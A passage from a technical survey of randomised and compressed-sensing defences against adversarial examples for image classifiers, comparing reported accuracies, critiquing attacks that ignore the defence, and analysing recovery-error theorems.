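| PGD, 100 steps | 0% | 44.32% |
| EOT, 100 draws | – | 40.19% |
| BPDA, 40 steps | – | 19.65% |
| BPDA with EOT | – | 19.1% |

Against GraCIAS, PGD does less damage than a single-step attack, and even less when it runs for more steps. This makes sense for an attack that ignores the defence, because the extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the undefended network. It would be strange for an attack on the whole system. BPDA, which takes the defence into account, halves the accuracy. On clean images, GraCIAS lowers accuracy by 16 points for Inception V3 and 23 points for ResNet-50.

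Averaging gradients over random draws (EOT) adds almost nothing to BPDA. Shukla and colleagues conclude that their defence has too many random parts for EOT to capture. Another possible reason is that the identity approximates a strong blur poorly, which makes the gradient wrong, and averaging over many draws does not correct it.

Shukla and colleagues report 41.94% accuracy for GraCIAS on ResNet-50 under BPDA, an attack that uses approximate gradients. They compare this with the published 36% for BaRT, a defence that applies random image transformations in random order. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) later found that the approximate gradients in BaRT's own evaluation were ineffective, so the evaluation had overstated BaRT's robustness. A stronger test of GraCIAS would likewise compute gradients through the actual projection instead of approximating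 them.

Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina use random projections for detection. They project each input onto many random subspaces and flag it if the results are inconsistent. The attacker's perturbation must therefore change the label while keeping the results consistent. An attacker who knows about the detector can add the consistency condition to the loss that PGD maximises.

### Random filters inside the network

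Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters*, move the randomness inside the network. A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across an image, computing one weighted sum at each position. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, they replace 48 of the 64 filters in the first layer of ResNet-18, a common image network, with random ones that are redrawn each time the network processes an input. Only the other 16 filters and the later layers are trained.

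The justification extends the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to convolutions. Let F be a filter that covers r × r pixels, with independent random entries of mean 0 and variance 1/r². If F∗x is the filter's output on image x, then, apart from effects at the borders,

E⟨F∗x, F∗y⟩ = ⟨x, y⟩

for any two images x and y. Each pixel lies in r² of the patches that the filter visits, so the inner products of matching patches add up to r²⟨x, y⟩, and the variance of 1/r² cancels the extra factor.

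Trained filters can have a non-zero mean, which biases the result, so the theorem requires a minimum number of random filters. This minimum rises with the layer's width and the size of its trained weights, so Dong and Xu choose the narrow first layer and penalise large weights in its trained filters.

The theorem helps to explain why the network can still classify clean images, but it gives no protection against an attack. Setting both x and y to the perturbation shows that its squared length is also preserved on average, as in the linear case. The random filters don't erase any information either. In the usual CIFAR version of ResNet-18, a first-layer filter covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 values, and 48 random filters are enough to capture all of them. Any extra robustness must come from redrawing the filters, and Dong and Xu describe the projection as a way of injecting noise.

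The defence combines the filters with adversarial training. For each batch of images, the algorithm draws random filters, runs ten steps of PGD against the network with those filters, draws new ones, and then updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples. In the tests, the attacker also knows one draw in full, but the system uses another. Both training and testing therefore use transfer attacks between closely related networks.

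### How much the random filters add

The next table gives the main results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PGD and AutoAttack use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The two noise methods add random numbers to the network's internal values or multiply those values by random numbers.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 81.84% | 52.16% | 47.69% | 0.35% |
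| With additive noise | 81.24% | 57.61% | 62.25% | 73.44% |
| With multiplicative noise | 83.16% | 59.49% | 63.78% | 78.28% |
| With random projection filters | 83.79% | 61.27% | 64.38% | 79.43% |

All four networks had adversarial training, so the experiment does not show what the random filters would achieve without it. Adversarial training alone reaches 52.16% accuracy under PGD, and the random filters add 9.1 points. Multiplicative noise, which has no distance-preservation theorem, adds 7.3 points, so the advantage specific to random projection is about 1.8 points. This advantage persisted over five runs. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, it was 4.8 points.

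The gains were even larger on ImageNet. Under a 50-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255, ResNet-50 reached 55.41% accuracy with random filters, compared with 39.19% with adversarial training alone.

Dong and Xu also varied the number and placement of random filters on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell to 73.60% when every first-layer filter was random, and accuracy under PGD fell to 58.26% when only a tenth of them were. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 63.57% with random filters in the second layer, 53.39% in the sixth and 48.06% in the fourteenth, the last only slightly higher than with adversarial training alone.

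They take this decline as support for the theorem, which requires more random filters in wider layers. But they kept the number of random filters at 48, while the standard ResNet-18 has 64 filters in the second layer, 128 in the sixth and 512 in the fourteenth. The share of filters that are random therefore falls from 75% to 9%, and the resulting drop in noise could explain the decline without the theorem.

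The DeepFool and AutoAttack columns should be read with caution. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between classes, which would explain why every kind of noise raises accuracy from below 1% to above 70%.

AutoAttack includes PGD, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as PGD alone. It does for the network without randomness, but all three random networks are more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. On WideResNet-34-10, a larger network, accuracy with random filters is 68.71% under AutoAttack and 63.71% under PGD.

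*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes the same pattern in another group of random defences to AutoAttack's code, which accepts an adversarial example after the model misclassifies it once, even though this may happen by chance. A corrected version tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy, and its results were close to those of PGD with EOT. The same fault probably inflates the random filters' AutoAttack scores.

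### What happened when an attacker averaged

Dong and Xu don't average over draws of the filters in any of their attacks, including the FGSM and PGD attacks in their comparison with Learn2Perturb, a noise defence. This averaging was already well known. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had used it, as EOT, against randomised classifiers, and *Learn2Perturb* (2020) had reported 53.34% on CIFAR-10 with the gradient averaged over 80 draws.

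The only independent test of this kind is an informal one, posted in a thread on the project's GitHub page titled *EOT attack can break through this method*. A user reported that the defence scored 60% under 20 steps of PGD but only 42% when the attack averaged over random draws of the filters. Adversarial training alone, which has no randomness to average over, scored 52.16% in the original paper. If the user's figure is right, adding the random filters made the network about ten points less robust than adversarial training alone.

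The post does not give the number of draws. Other users in the thread had trouble reproducing even the original scores, in one case apparently because the trained weights had not loaded. But in a reply evidently written by the developers, they accept that the defence may do worse under EOT. They explain that the training makes attacks transfer less well between draws but does not directly make the network more robust, and they suggest using EOT during training as well.

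A drop of 18 points would not be unusual. *DRIFT* (2025) tested a different random defence and found that the defence's accuracy fell by about 19 points when the number of averaged draws increased from 5 to 20, at perturbation budgets of 4/255 to 8/255.

### Later uses of the random filters

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) fixes the random filters before training instead of redrawing them. It trains several networks with different filters and takes a majority vote of their predictions. An attacker who knows all the networks then has no randomness to average over.

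*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) also uses the random filters, in a medical-imaging system called Robust-MAIL. The system applies them in many of its network's layers and adds random noise to the network's attention maps, which weight the parts of the image. On HAM10000, a skin-lesion image dataset, Robust-MAIL scored 65.6% under PGD, while the same network with only random projection filters as its defence scored 59.5%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, the scores were 90.5% and 80.8%.

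The attacks were weaker than their standard versions. PGD had a budget of 4/255 but a step size of 10/255, so each step exceeds the budget and clipping sets the pixel value to exactly 4/255 above or below the original. The attack can only switch between these two values and cannot make the small adjustments PGD normally relies on. Dhar and colleagues ran AutoAttack and Square Attack on a substitute network, ResNet-101, and transferred the resulting adversarial examples to the defended network.

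They also removed the random parts in turn. On HAM10000, accuracy under attack was 0% with none of them and 65.58% with all of them. Networks with adversarial training usually score well above zero at such a budget, so the 0% baseline probably lacked it. If so, some of the difference is due to adversarial training rather than the random parts.

### The strongest attack in each paper

A white-box attacker doesn't need to average over random draws when the projection is fixed, because they can compute the gradient through the known matrices. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Carbone and colleagues tried computing this gradient. Among the papers that redraw their randomness for each input, only Shukla and colleagues averaged over the draws, and their strongest attack replaced the defence with the identity.

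| Defence | When it draws the randomness | Strongest attack in the paper | Averaged over draws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Before training | One gradient step on another network | No |
| RP-Ensemble | Before training | PGD and Carlini–Wagner on the undefended network | No |
| RP-Regularizer | During training only | PGD and Carlini–Wagner on the undefended network | No |
| GraCIAS | For every input | BPDA with EOT | Yes |
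| Random projection filters | At every pass | PGD with up to 100 steps, on one draw | No |
| Robust-MAIL | At every pass | PGD with up to 100 steps | Not in the main results |

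## How do the compressed-sensing defences work?

The compressed-sensing defences differ in what they assume about the original image and in how they rebuild it. Some throw away random parts of the image and fill in the gaps. Others start from the whole image and remove whatever does not fit their assumptions.

### Dropping pixels and filling them in

Guo, Rana and colleagues proposed an early version in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2018). They keep a random selection of pixels and look for a new image that roughly matches them and otherwise has as little total variation as possible. Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ.

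Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 10, 30 and 14, and the defence drops the middle one. Any replacement between 10 and 14 differs from its two neighbours by a total of 4, while the value 30 differs by a total of 36. The reconstruction favours small differences, so the rebuilt pixel lies between its neighbours, whatever the attacker did to the original. A perturbation on a kept pixel remains, except for what the smoothing removes.

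Only the choice of pixels is random. Gradients can still pass through this step, because dropping a known set of pixels is a linear operation. But an iterative solver carries out the minimisation before the image reaches the network, and the usual layer-by-layer calculation of the gradient stops at the solver.

ME-Net, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, also drops random pixels, but it fills them in by assuming that the image's matrix of pixel values has low rank. This means that every row is a mixture of the same few patterns. For example, if a rank-one matrix has the rows (2, 4) and (3, ?), the missing entry must be 6. Photographs have low rank only approximately, so the algorithm looks for a low-rank matrix close to the kept pixels by shrinking or deleting the weakest patterns. The network trains on images rebuilt from many different random selections of pixels.

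As before, the randomness comes from the mask. The step that deletes weak patterns has no usable gradient, because a tiny change to the image can push a pattern across the cut-off and add or remove it completely.

### Keeping the largest coefficients

The simplest defence of this kind uses no randomness. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, put a "sparsifying front end" before the classifier. It computes the image's wavelet coefficients, keeps the K largest in absolute value, sets the rest to zero and converts the result back into an image. They then retrain the classifier on images processed the same way.

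Suppose the image has N pixels and exactly K non-zero coefficients, and the perturbation is too small to change which coefficients are largest. The front end then returns the whole image plus only the part of the perturbation that lies in the K chosen directions.

Marzi and colleagues analyse a linear classifier whose weights w are independent random numbers with mean and median zero. They prove that the front end reduces the effect of an oblivious ℓ∞ attack to about K/N of its original size. An attacker who knows about the front end can aim at the part of w that lies in the K directions, but the effect still shrinks to roughly K/N of its original size, up to a power of log N, provided that each wavelet covers only a small part of the image.

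The assumption of random weights may not hold for a trained linear classifier. Training builds the weights out of the training images, so they may be concentrated in the same coefficients that the images use. If all of w lay in the K chosen directions, the front end would not weaken the attack.

The experiment used a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, the perturbation budget was 0.25, and the front end kept 2% of the coefficients.

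| | No front end | With front end |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Oblivious attack | 0% | 97.31% |
| Attack that uses the front end | 0% | 94.62% |

When the front end kept more coefficients, the informed attack did less damage than the oblivious one. The best informed attack would do at least as much damage as an oblivious one, so the formula for the attack must have been suboptimal. It targets the coefficients that are largest in the clean image, but the perturbation can change which coefficients are largest.

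Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, fixed this by updating the set of coefficients as the attack proceeds. They also moved from linear classifiers to neural networks and tried three ways of computing the gradient through the front end. The first, BPDA with the identity, ignores the front end on the backward pass. The second passes the gradient only through the coefficients currently kept. The third does the same but repeatedly re-estimates which coefficients will be kept. The table shows accuracy on MNIST with a budget of 0.2, for a network whose front end keeps 3.5% of the coefficients.

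| Attack | No defence | Identity | Kept coefficients | Re-estimated coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.01% | 85.35% | 88.18% | 85.84% |
| FGSM in many small steps | 6.34% | 74.97% | 79.88% | 75.33% |
| PGD, 100 random starts | 5.12% | 64.62% | 65.48% | 61.04% |

The second method uses the exact derivative of the front end wherever the selection stays the same, yet it gives the weakest attack in all three rows. This is probably because a discarded coefficient has a derivative of zero until it displaces another, so the exact gradient does not show that changing the coefficient could help. A cruder gradient that ignores the selection avoids this problem.

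The front end reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 99.31% to 98.97%. The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, which has no ℓ∞ limit, still reduced accuracy to 0.92%, but it changed at least one pixel by more than 0.2 in 94.18% of its images.

### Separating the image from the corruption

Keeping the largest coefficients is a poor defence against an attacker who changes a few pixels by a large amount. One very bright pixel spreads over all the cosine coefficients, including the largest. Bafna and colleagues therefore estimate the image and the corruption together. They model the received image as

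y = x + e,

where x has only k large cosine coefficients and e is non-zero in at most t pixels. The defender does not know which pixels these are or how far the attacker moved them.

The two parts can be told apart because they are sparse in different ways. A change to one pixel takes many cosine waves to describe, and a cosine wave covers many pixels. The algorithm, called iterative hard thresholding, starts with both estimates at zero and repeats two updates:

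1. Subtract the current estimate of the corruption from y, compute the cosine coefficients and keep the k largest. This is the new estimate of the image.
2. Subtract the previous estimate of the image from y and keep the t largest pixel values. This is the new estimate of the corruption.

In symbols, with F for the cosine transform, x̂ for the estimated coefficients and H_k for the operation that keeps the k largest entries,

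x̂_{i+1} = H_k(F(y − e_i)) and e_{i+1} = H_t(y − F⁻¹x̂_i).

If every pixel in a row of eight has the value 64, the constant cosine coefficient alone describes the row, so k = 1. If the attacker then raises the third pixel to 192, t = 1 and the true corruption is 128.

| Round | Estimated value of the row | Estimated change to the third pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 192 |
| 2 | 56 | 112 |
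| 3 | 66 | 136 |
| 4 | 63 | 126 |
| True value | 64 | 128 |

In round 1, the algorithm keeps only the constant coefficient, which replaces each pixel in the row with the row's average, (7 × 64 + 192)/8 = 80. The image estimate is still zero at this point, so the algorithm attributes the third pixel's entire value, 192, to the attack.

In round 2, subtracting 192 from the third pixel leaves zero, and the row's average falls to 56. Subtracting the earlier estimate of 80 from every pixel in the received row leaves 112 in the third pixel and −16 in the others, so the new estimate of the corruption is 112.

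In round 3, the third pixel becomes 192 − 112 = 80, which gives an average of 66. The corruption becomes 192 − 56 = 136. The error shrinks eightfold every two rounds. A defence that kept only the largest coefficient would have stopped at 80.

The method fails if the attacker can change too many pixels. If four of the eight pixels are 64 and the other four are 192, the original row could have been all 64 with four pixels raised or all 192 with four lowered, and no algorithm can determine which. The recovery theorem therefore limits the product of k and t relative to the number of pixels.

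### What the robust Fourier transform achieved

Bafna and colleagues trained their networks on images reduced to the largest of their 784 cosine coefficients, keeping 40 for MNIST and 35 for Fashion-MNIST. They first tested the defence against JSMA, an attack that uses the network's derivatives to find the most influential pixels. Corrupting 30 pixels lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the correction raised it to 83.1%. The table shows accuracy before and after correction for different numbers of corrupted pixels.

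| Corrupted pixels | MNIST, attacked | MNIST, corrected | Fashion-MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| 10 | 83.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 86.9% |
| 30 | 41.0% | 86.1% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| 55 | 31.1% | 77.7% | 16.5% | 80.2% |

The ℓ0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest set of pixels that changes the label, fooled the networks on every image. Correction restored accuracy to 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST but only to 72.8% on MNIST. In this test, the defender was told how many pixels the attacker had changed in each image, which a real defender would not know.

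A variant of the algorithm defends against the adversarial patch that makes classifiers label images "toaster". The patch covers too many pixels for the original algorithm, but they are all in one place. The variant treats each square block of the image in turn as corrupted, and chooses the block whose removal leaves the sparsest image. On 700 ImageNet photographs, the patch reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.4% to 12.0%, and the correction raised it to 59.7%. The share of images labelled "toaster" fell from 85.7% to 4.7%.

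All of these attacks were oblivious. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that "current attacks were not designed to reverse engineer our defense".

Against an attacker who did try, they proposed the random starting point mentioned earlier, but the example with eight pixels suggests that this would add little. If the first estimate of the row were 100 instead of 0, the result would differ by 12.5 after two rounds, about 1.6 after four and about 0.2 after six. The difference shrinks because the algorithm converges to the right answer from any starting point. Some variation could remain for real images, which are only approximately sparse.

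They also describe the defence as non-differentiable. The obstacle is again the selection of the largest entries. Once the selections settle, every other operation is linear. In the example, the estimate converges to the average of the seven untouched pixels, so its derivative is 1/7 for each of those pixels and zero for the third pixel. These derivatives are correct, but they don't show what would happen if the algorithm selected a different pixel.

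### A different algorithm for each norm

Iterative hard thresholding works only when the corruption is confined to a few pixels. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, extended the approach to attackers who change every pixel slightly. They call the general scheme Compressive Recovery Defense (CRD) and use a different algorithm for each norm.

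For ℓ2 attacks they use basis pursuit, which is the ℓ1 recovery described earlier, with η as the limit on the error. The matrix is now the inverse cosine transform F⁻¹, which is square and preserves lengths, so no information is missing and the problem has a simple solution. It moves every coefficient of the received image towards zero by the same amount λ, and sets to zero any coefficient smaller than λ. This operation is called soft thresholding:

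S_λ(u) = sign(u)·max(|u| − λ, 0).

The value of λ is the one that makes the ℓ2 length of the total change equal to η. If the coefficients are (10, 3, 1) and η = 3, the answer is (8, 1, 0), because the changes of 2, 2 and 1 have an ℓ2 length of 3.

The defence against ℓ∞ attacks uses a modified Dantzig selector. It also minimises the ℓ1 norm, but with separate limits on how much any single coefficient and any single pixel can change. The coefficient limit alone would give soft thresholding with a fixed λ. A small change to every pixel can add up to a large change in one coefficient, so without the pixel limit the rebuilt image could differ greatly from the original.

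Each network was trained on both the original images and compressed copies. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, where the network classified 84.9% of clean images correctly. BIM, the basic iterative method, is an earlier attack similar to PGD but without the random start.

| Attack | Norm | Attacked | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ0 | 8.7% | 83.0% with hard thresholding, 67.0% with basis pursuit |
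| JSMA | ℓ0 | 2.7% | 63.2% with hard thresholding, 67.3% with basis pursuit |
| Carlini–Wagner | ℓ2 | 8.7% | 72.3% with basis pursuit |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 | 7.7% | 71.6% with basis pursuit |
| BIM | ℓ∞ | 7.4% | 49.4% with the Dantzig selector |

A separate test used images enlarged to 125 × 125 pixels and an attack that changes only one pixel. The attack reduced accuracy from 77.4% to zero, and hard thresholding restored it to 71.8%.

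The two ℓ2 attacks made very small perturbations, with average ℓ2 lengths of 0.12 and 0.11. Both stop just past the boundary between two classes, where a slight disturbance can undo them. BIM, an ℓ∞ attack, could change each pixel value by up to 0.015, or about 4/255, which allows an ℓ2 length of up to 0.83. Dhaliwal and Hambrook expected weaker results against ℓ∞ attacks because their perturbations can have a larger ℓ2 length.

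They computed the attacks without the recovery step, and the defence was not randomised in these tests. They argue that basis pursuit and the Dantzig selector are hard to reverse engineer because each requires solving an optimisation problem. But for basis pursuit against ℓ2 attacks, the solution is soft thresholding, which has a simple derivative almost everywhere. An external solver interrupts the gradient calculation, but an attacker can replace it with the soft-thresholding formula.

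### Choosing the algorithm automatically

Dhaliwal and Hambrook's defence requires the defender to know which norm the attacker uses. Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav (2021) try to remove this requirement in *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*. Their algorithm, CAD, has four recovery methods. Three are versions of basis pursuit with different limits on the error, meant for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The fourth is CoSaMP, a greedy algorithm that builds a set of large coefficients step by step.

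CAD's selection rule comes from multi-armed bandit theory, which covers how to choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. CAD processes each image as follows.

1. Choose one of the four methods at random, favouring those with high scores.
2. Rebuild the image, keep its k largest coefficients, and subtract the result from the received image.
3. Check whether the remainder looks like the kind of attack that the method is meant for. For example, a few large values suggest an ℓ0 attack.
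4. Raise the method's score if the remainder fits and lower it if it does not.
5. Stop when one method has a probability above 80%, when the remainder is small enough to suggest a clean image, or when the rounds run out. Use the method with the highest score, or CoSaMP if no score is positive.

The randomness is in the first step, and Gupta and colleagues call the algorithm "completely non-deterministic". But the four methods differ much less than you would expect from their names. The transform is again square and length-preserving, so all three versions of basis pursuit are soft thresholding with different values of λ. For MNIST, their error limits are 2.25, 0.3 and 1.12. With this transform, CoSaMP keeps the k largest coefficients unchanged.

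Soft thresholding keeps the coefficients in the same order by size. If the solvers run to completion, all four methods therefore select the same k coefficients, apart from any that shrink to zero, and differ only in how much they shrink them. An attacker who cannot predict which method CAD will choose still knows nearly everything about the image that will reach the classifier. The steps without a usable gradient are the selection of the k largest coefficients and the yes-or-no checks that determine the scores.

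The reported accuracies are high. The budget for PGD and FGSM was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST, attacked | MNIST, with CAD | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.45% | – | 84.41% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 93.9% | 0.0% | 75.33% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 99.75% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 1.5% | 86.46% | 0.45% | 75.53% |
| JSMA | 0.0% | 94.9% | 12.4% | 71.6% |

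On MNIST, the score is higher under PGD than on clean images. The samples differ, with 10,000 clean images and 1,000 attacked ones, but a strong attack on the whole system should not raise the score. Gupta and colleagues call their attacks white-box because the attacker knows the classifier's weights. But they computed the adversarial examples on the classifier alone and applied CAD afterwards, so the attacks were oblivious to the defence. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 250 images per attack.

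### Masking random frequencies

Peck and Goossens also discard data at random, but they discard frequencies instead of pixels. Their robust width defence computes the Fourier coefficients of the received image and keeps each one with a fixed probability. It then rebuilds the image from the kept coefficients, assuming that the original is approximately sparse in a second basis of wavelets or shearlets. Shearlets resemble wavelets but are elongated so that they can follow edges.

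Starting from an empty image, the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the current estimate. Replace those that the mask kept with the values from the received image, and leave the others as they are.
2. Convert the result to wavelets or shearlets, and apply soft thresholding.

If Φ is the masked Fourier transform, Φ* its reverse, Ψ the wavelet or shearlet transform and y the kept coefficients of the received image, one round is

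u_t = S_λ(u_{t−1} + ΨΦ*(y − ΦΨ⁻¹u_{t−1})).

The first step keeps the estimate close to the received image. The second makes the estimate sparser, which gradually fills in the missing frequencies with values that fit the rest of the image.

In the settings chosen for four ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the mask keeps between 76% and 92% of the coefficients, so a perturbation chosen without knowledge of the mask loses only 8% to 24% of its squared length on average. If the mask kept every coefficient and the second basis were orthonormal, the first step would restore the received image in every round, and the whole algorithm would be equivalent to a single soft thresholding. Much of the cleaning must therefore come from the threshold, which is not random.

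The mask is the only source of randomness, and the defence draws a new one for every input. For a given mask, each step has a derivative almost everywhere. Soft thresholding has no jumps, unlike the selection of the largest coefficients, but its derivative is zero for every coefficient below the threshold. The gradient also has to pass through all 26 to 64 rounds of the algorithm, and Peck and Goossens warn that it may shrink to nothing or grow out of control, even though no single step blocks it.

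They used an automatic search, with 1,000 trials on 1,024 images, to choose the basis, threshold, number of rounds and mask size. The search measured robustness on adversarial examples computed for the undefended classifier at a budget of 4/255, so it selected the settings that worked best against an oblivious attack.

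## Does a guarantee of accurate recovery make the classifier robust?

Several compressed-sensing defences come with a theorem that the recovered image is close to the original if the original is sparse and the perturbation stays within some limit. This doesn't guarantee that the classifier will give both images the same label. For attacks that change every pixel slightly, these theorems guarantee less robustness than the classifier already has without the recovery step. For attacks that change a few pixels, they guarantee more, but only for far fewer pixels than were corrupted in the experiments.

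### From a nearby image to the right label

Suppose a network labels an image x correctly and gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance τ of x. An attacker adds a perturbation of length ε to x, and the recovery step returns an image within a distance C of x. If C is less than τ, the network labels the recovered image correctly, because that image is also within τ of x. The recovery bound gives no such guarantee when C is greater than τ. Peck and Goossens prove a proposition of this kind for their own defence.

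The network already withstands every perturbation smaller than τ without the recovery step. Recovery therefore improves the guarantee only if C is smaller than ε, so that the rebuilt image is always closer to the original than the most strongly perturbed image an attacker could produce.

Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that an image recovered close to the original may still be misclassified. They note that there may be adversarial examples within the recovery error of the original. If so, an attacker could look for an input that their algorithm turns into one of them.

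### When the attacker changes a few pixels

The main theorem of Bafna and colleagues covers an attacker who changes at most t of an image's n pixels, by any amount. The defender wants the k largest cosine coefficients of the original image. Let T be the ℓ2 length of all its other coefficients. After enough rounds of iterative hard thresholding, the ℓ2 error in the recovered coefficients is at most a constant times

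√(kt/n) · T,

and the error in any single coefficient is at most a constant times √(t/n) · T.

The size of the corruption affects only the number of rounds. If the image has exactly k non-zero coefficients, T is zero and the algorithm converges to the original, so the label cannot change. Real photographs have a non-zero T, but the factor √(kt/n) shrinks its effect. This is why Bafna and colleagues train their networks on images reduced to k coefficients. Recovering the whole image would leave an error of about T, even if the attacker changed only one pixel.

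The theorem holds only if t is at most a constant times n/k. Dhaliwal and Hambrook point out that this condition is missing from the published statement, although the proof relies on it. They also work out explicit constants. Their version requires

27·c·k·t < n,

where c/n is an upper limit on the squared entries of the transform matrix. The n squared entries in each row add up to 1, so c is at least 1. For the 40 coefficients that Bafna and colleagues kept on MNIST, the left side is at least 1,080 for a single corrupted pixel, while n is only 784. With these constants, the theorem covers none of the corruption in that experiment.

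Dhaliwal and Hambrook enlarged their CIFAR-10 images for the one-pixel attack to meet the theorem's condition. With 15,625 pixels per colour channel, 275 coefficients and c = 2, the left side of the condition is 14,850. The other ℓ0 attacks they tested changed many more pixels than the theorem allows, and recovery still raised accuracy. Dhaliwal and Hambrook suggest that the restricted isometry property may hold for most sparse vectors even where it fails for some. That could explain the results against attacks that ignore the defence, but an attacker who knows the recovery step can search for vectors for which the property fails.

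They also prove a version that needs only 8·c·k·t < n, but its error bound includes at least twice the ℓ2 length of the corruption, so it is worse than the bound for leaving the image alone.

### Perturbations that are themselves sparse

A short proof shows that no accurate recovery step can remove a perturbation that keeps a sparse image sparse. Let S be the set of images with at most k non-zero coefficients, and suppose the recovery step returns every image in S unchanged, as it should when there is no attack. Take an image x in S and a perturbation δ such that x + δ is also in S.

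1. Since x + δ is in S, the recovery step returns x + δ.
2. The classifier therefore receives x + δ, exactly as it would without the defence.

If x + δ is sparse and fools the undefended classifier, it also fools the defended one, because recovery can't distinguish it from an unaltered photograph with the same coefficients and so leaves it unchanged. The proof holds for any recovery algorithm that leaves clean sparse images unchanged, including a random one that does so on every draw. Recovery can remove only the part of a perturbation that does not look like an image.

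An attacker can produce such a δ by adjusting the coefficients that x already uses. Brightening every pixel by 8/255, for instance, changes a single cosine coefficient. Whether some combination of these adjustments changes the label depends on the classifier. With k = 40 and n = 784, the attacker has 40 directions. By the law that Fawzi and colleagues tested, a perturbation limited to 40 random directions would have to be about √(784/40), or 4.4, times as long as an unrestricted one. The attacker's directions are the ones that make up the picture, and a trained classifier probably depends on them more than on random ones.

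A limit on the number of changed pixels avoids the problem, which is why the theorem of Bafna and colleagues is possible. The difference δ between two k-sparse images has at most 2k non-zero coefficients. Each coefficient spreads over the whole image, so no pixel of δ can exceed √(2ck/n)·‖δ‖. If only t pixels of δ are non-zero, then

‖δ‖² ≤ t · (2ck/n) · ‖δ‖²,

which is impossible for a non-zero δ when 2ckt < n. An attacker who may change only a few pixels therefore cannot turn one sparse image into another. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can, and Bafna and colleagues remark that no algorithm can give a good solution to their recovery problem in that case.

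The same idea limits every ℓ2 error bound. If the system receives the midpoint between two sparse images that are 2ε apart, the input could be an attacked version of either, with a perturbation of length ε. The recovery step's output must be at least ε away from one of the two. So no recovery method can guarantee an error below ε for all sparse images, which an improved guarantee would need. Randomness does not help much, because if the error were below ε with probability above one half for each image, some random draw would have to give an error below ε for both, which is impossible.

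A particular classifier may still be robust to changes between sparse images, but a bound on the recovery error cannot guarantee that robustness, which has to come from the classifier itself.

### When every pixel changes slightly

Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove two further theorems, for images with exactly k non-zero coefficients. The table compares their bounds with the error that remains if the defender skips the recovery step.

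| Limit on the attacker | Recovery method | Guaranteed ℓ2 error | Largest ℓ2 error without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 length at most η | Basis pursuit | 6η | η |
| At most η₁ per pixel and η₂ per coefficient | Modified Dantzig selector | 6√k·η₂ | √n·η₁ |

The ℓ2 bound is six times the size of the perturbation, which is looser than necessary because the cosine transform preserves lengths. The rebuilt image is within η of the received image, which is within η of the original, so the error is at most 2η. An attacker can reach that limit. Suppose the original coefficients are (10, 0) and η = 3. The attacker lowers the 10 to 7, and soft thresholding lowers it again to 4, so the final error is 6, twice the attacker's change of 3.

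In the ℓ∞ bound, η₂ can be as large as √n·η₁, which happens when the attacker brightens every pixel equally. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. With η₁ = 0.015 and k = 75, values from the paper's experiments, the bound for this perturbation is about 25, but the perturbation's length is only 0.48. A perturbation that spreads evenly over the coefficients gives a much smaller η₂. But even if η₂ equals η₁, the bound is smaller than the perturbation's maximum length, √n·η₁, only when k is below n/36, which allows at most 28 of the 1,024 coefficients.

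Dhaliwal and Hambrook also measured the actual error. On MNIST they added noise with an average length of 16.15, and basis pursuit left an average error of 8.20, against a bound of about 97. So recovery can remove about half of the noise even when the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful. However, this noise was random, so much of it fell on coefficients that the image barely uses, and an attacker can avoid those coefficients.

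### The robust width theorem

Peck and Goossens build their certificate on a theorem about ℓ1 recovery by Cahill and Mixon (2014), in *Robust width: A characterization of uniformly stable and robust compressed sensing*. A matrix Φ has the robust width property, with constants ρ and α, if every non-zero vector u with

‖Φu‖₂ ≤ α‖u‖₂

also satisfies ‖u‖₂ < ρ‖u‖₁. The ℓ1 norm is much larger than the ℓ2 norm only when a vector spreads over many entries. The property therefore means that Φ may nearly erase a spread-out vector but not a sparse one. Cahill and Mixon show that, up to constants, matrices with this property are exactly those for which ℓ1 recovery is stable. They also construct a matrix that has the property but lacks the restricted isometry property.

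Let E(x) be the ℓ1 distance from the image x to the nearest K-sparse vector. For noise of length at most ε, the theorem bounds the recovery error by

2ε/α + 4ρ·E(x), provided that ρ ≤ 1/(4√K).

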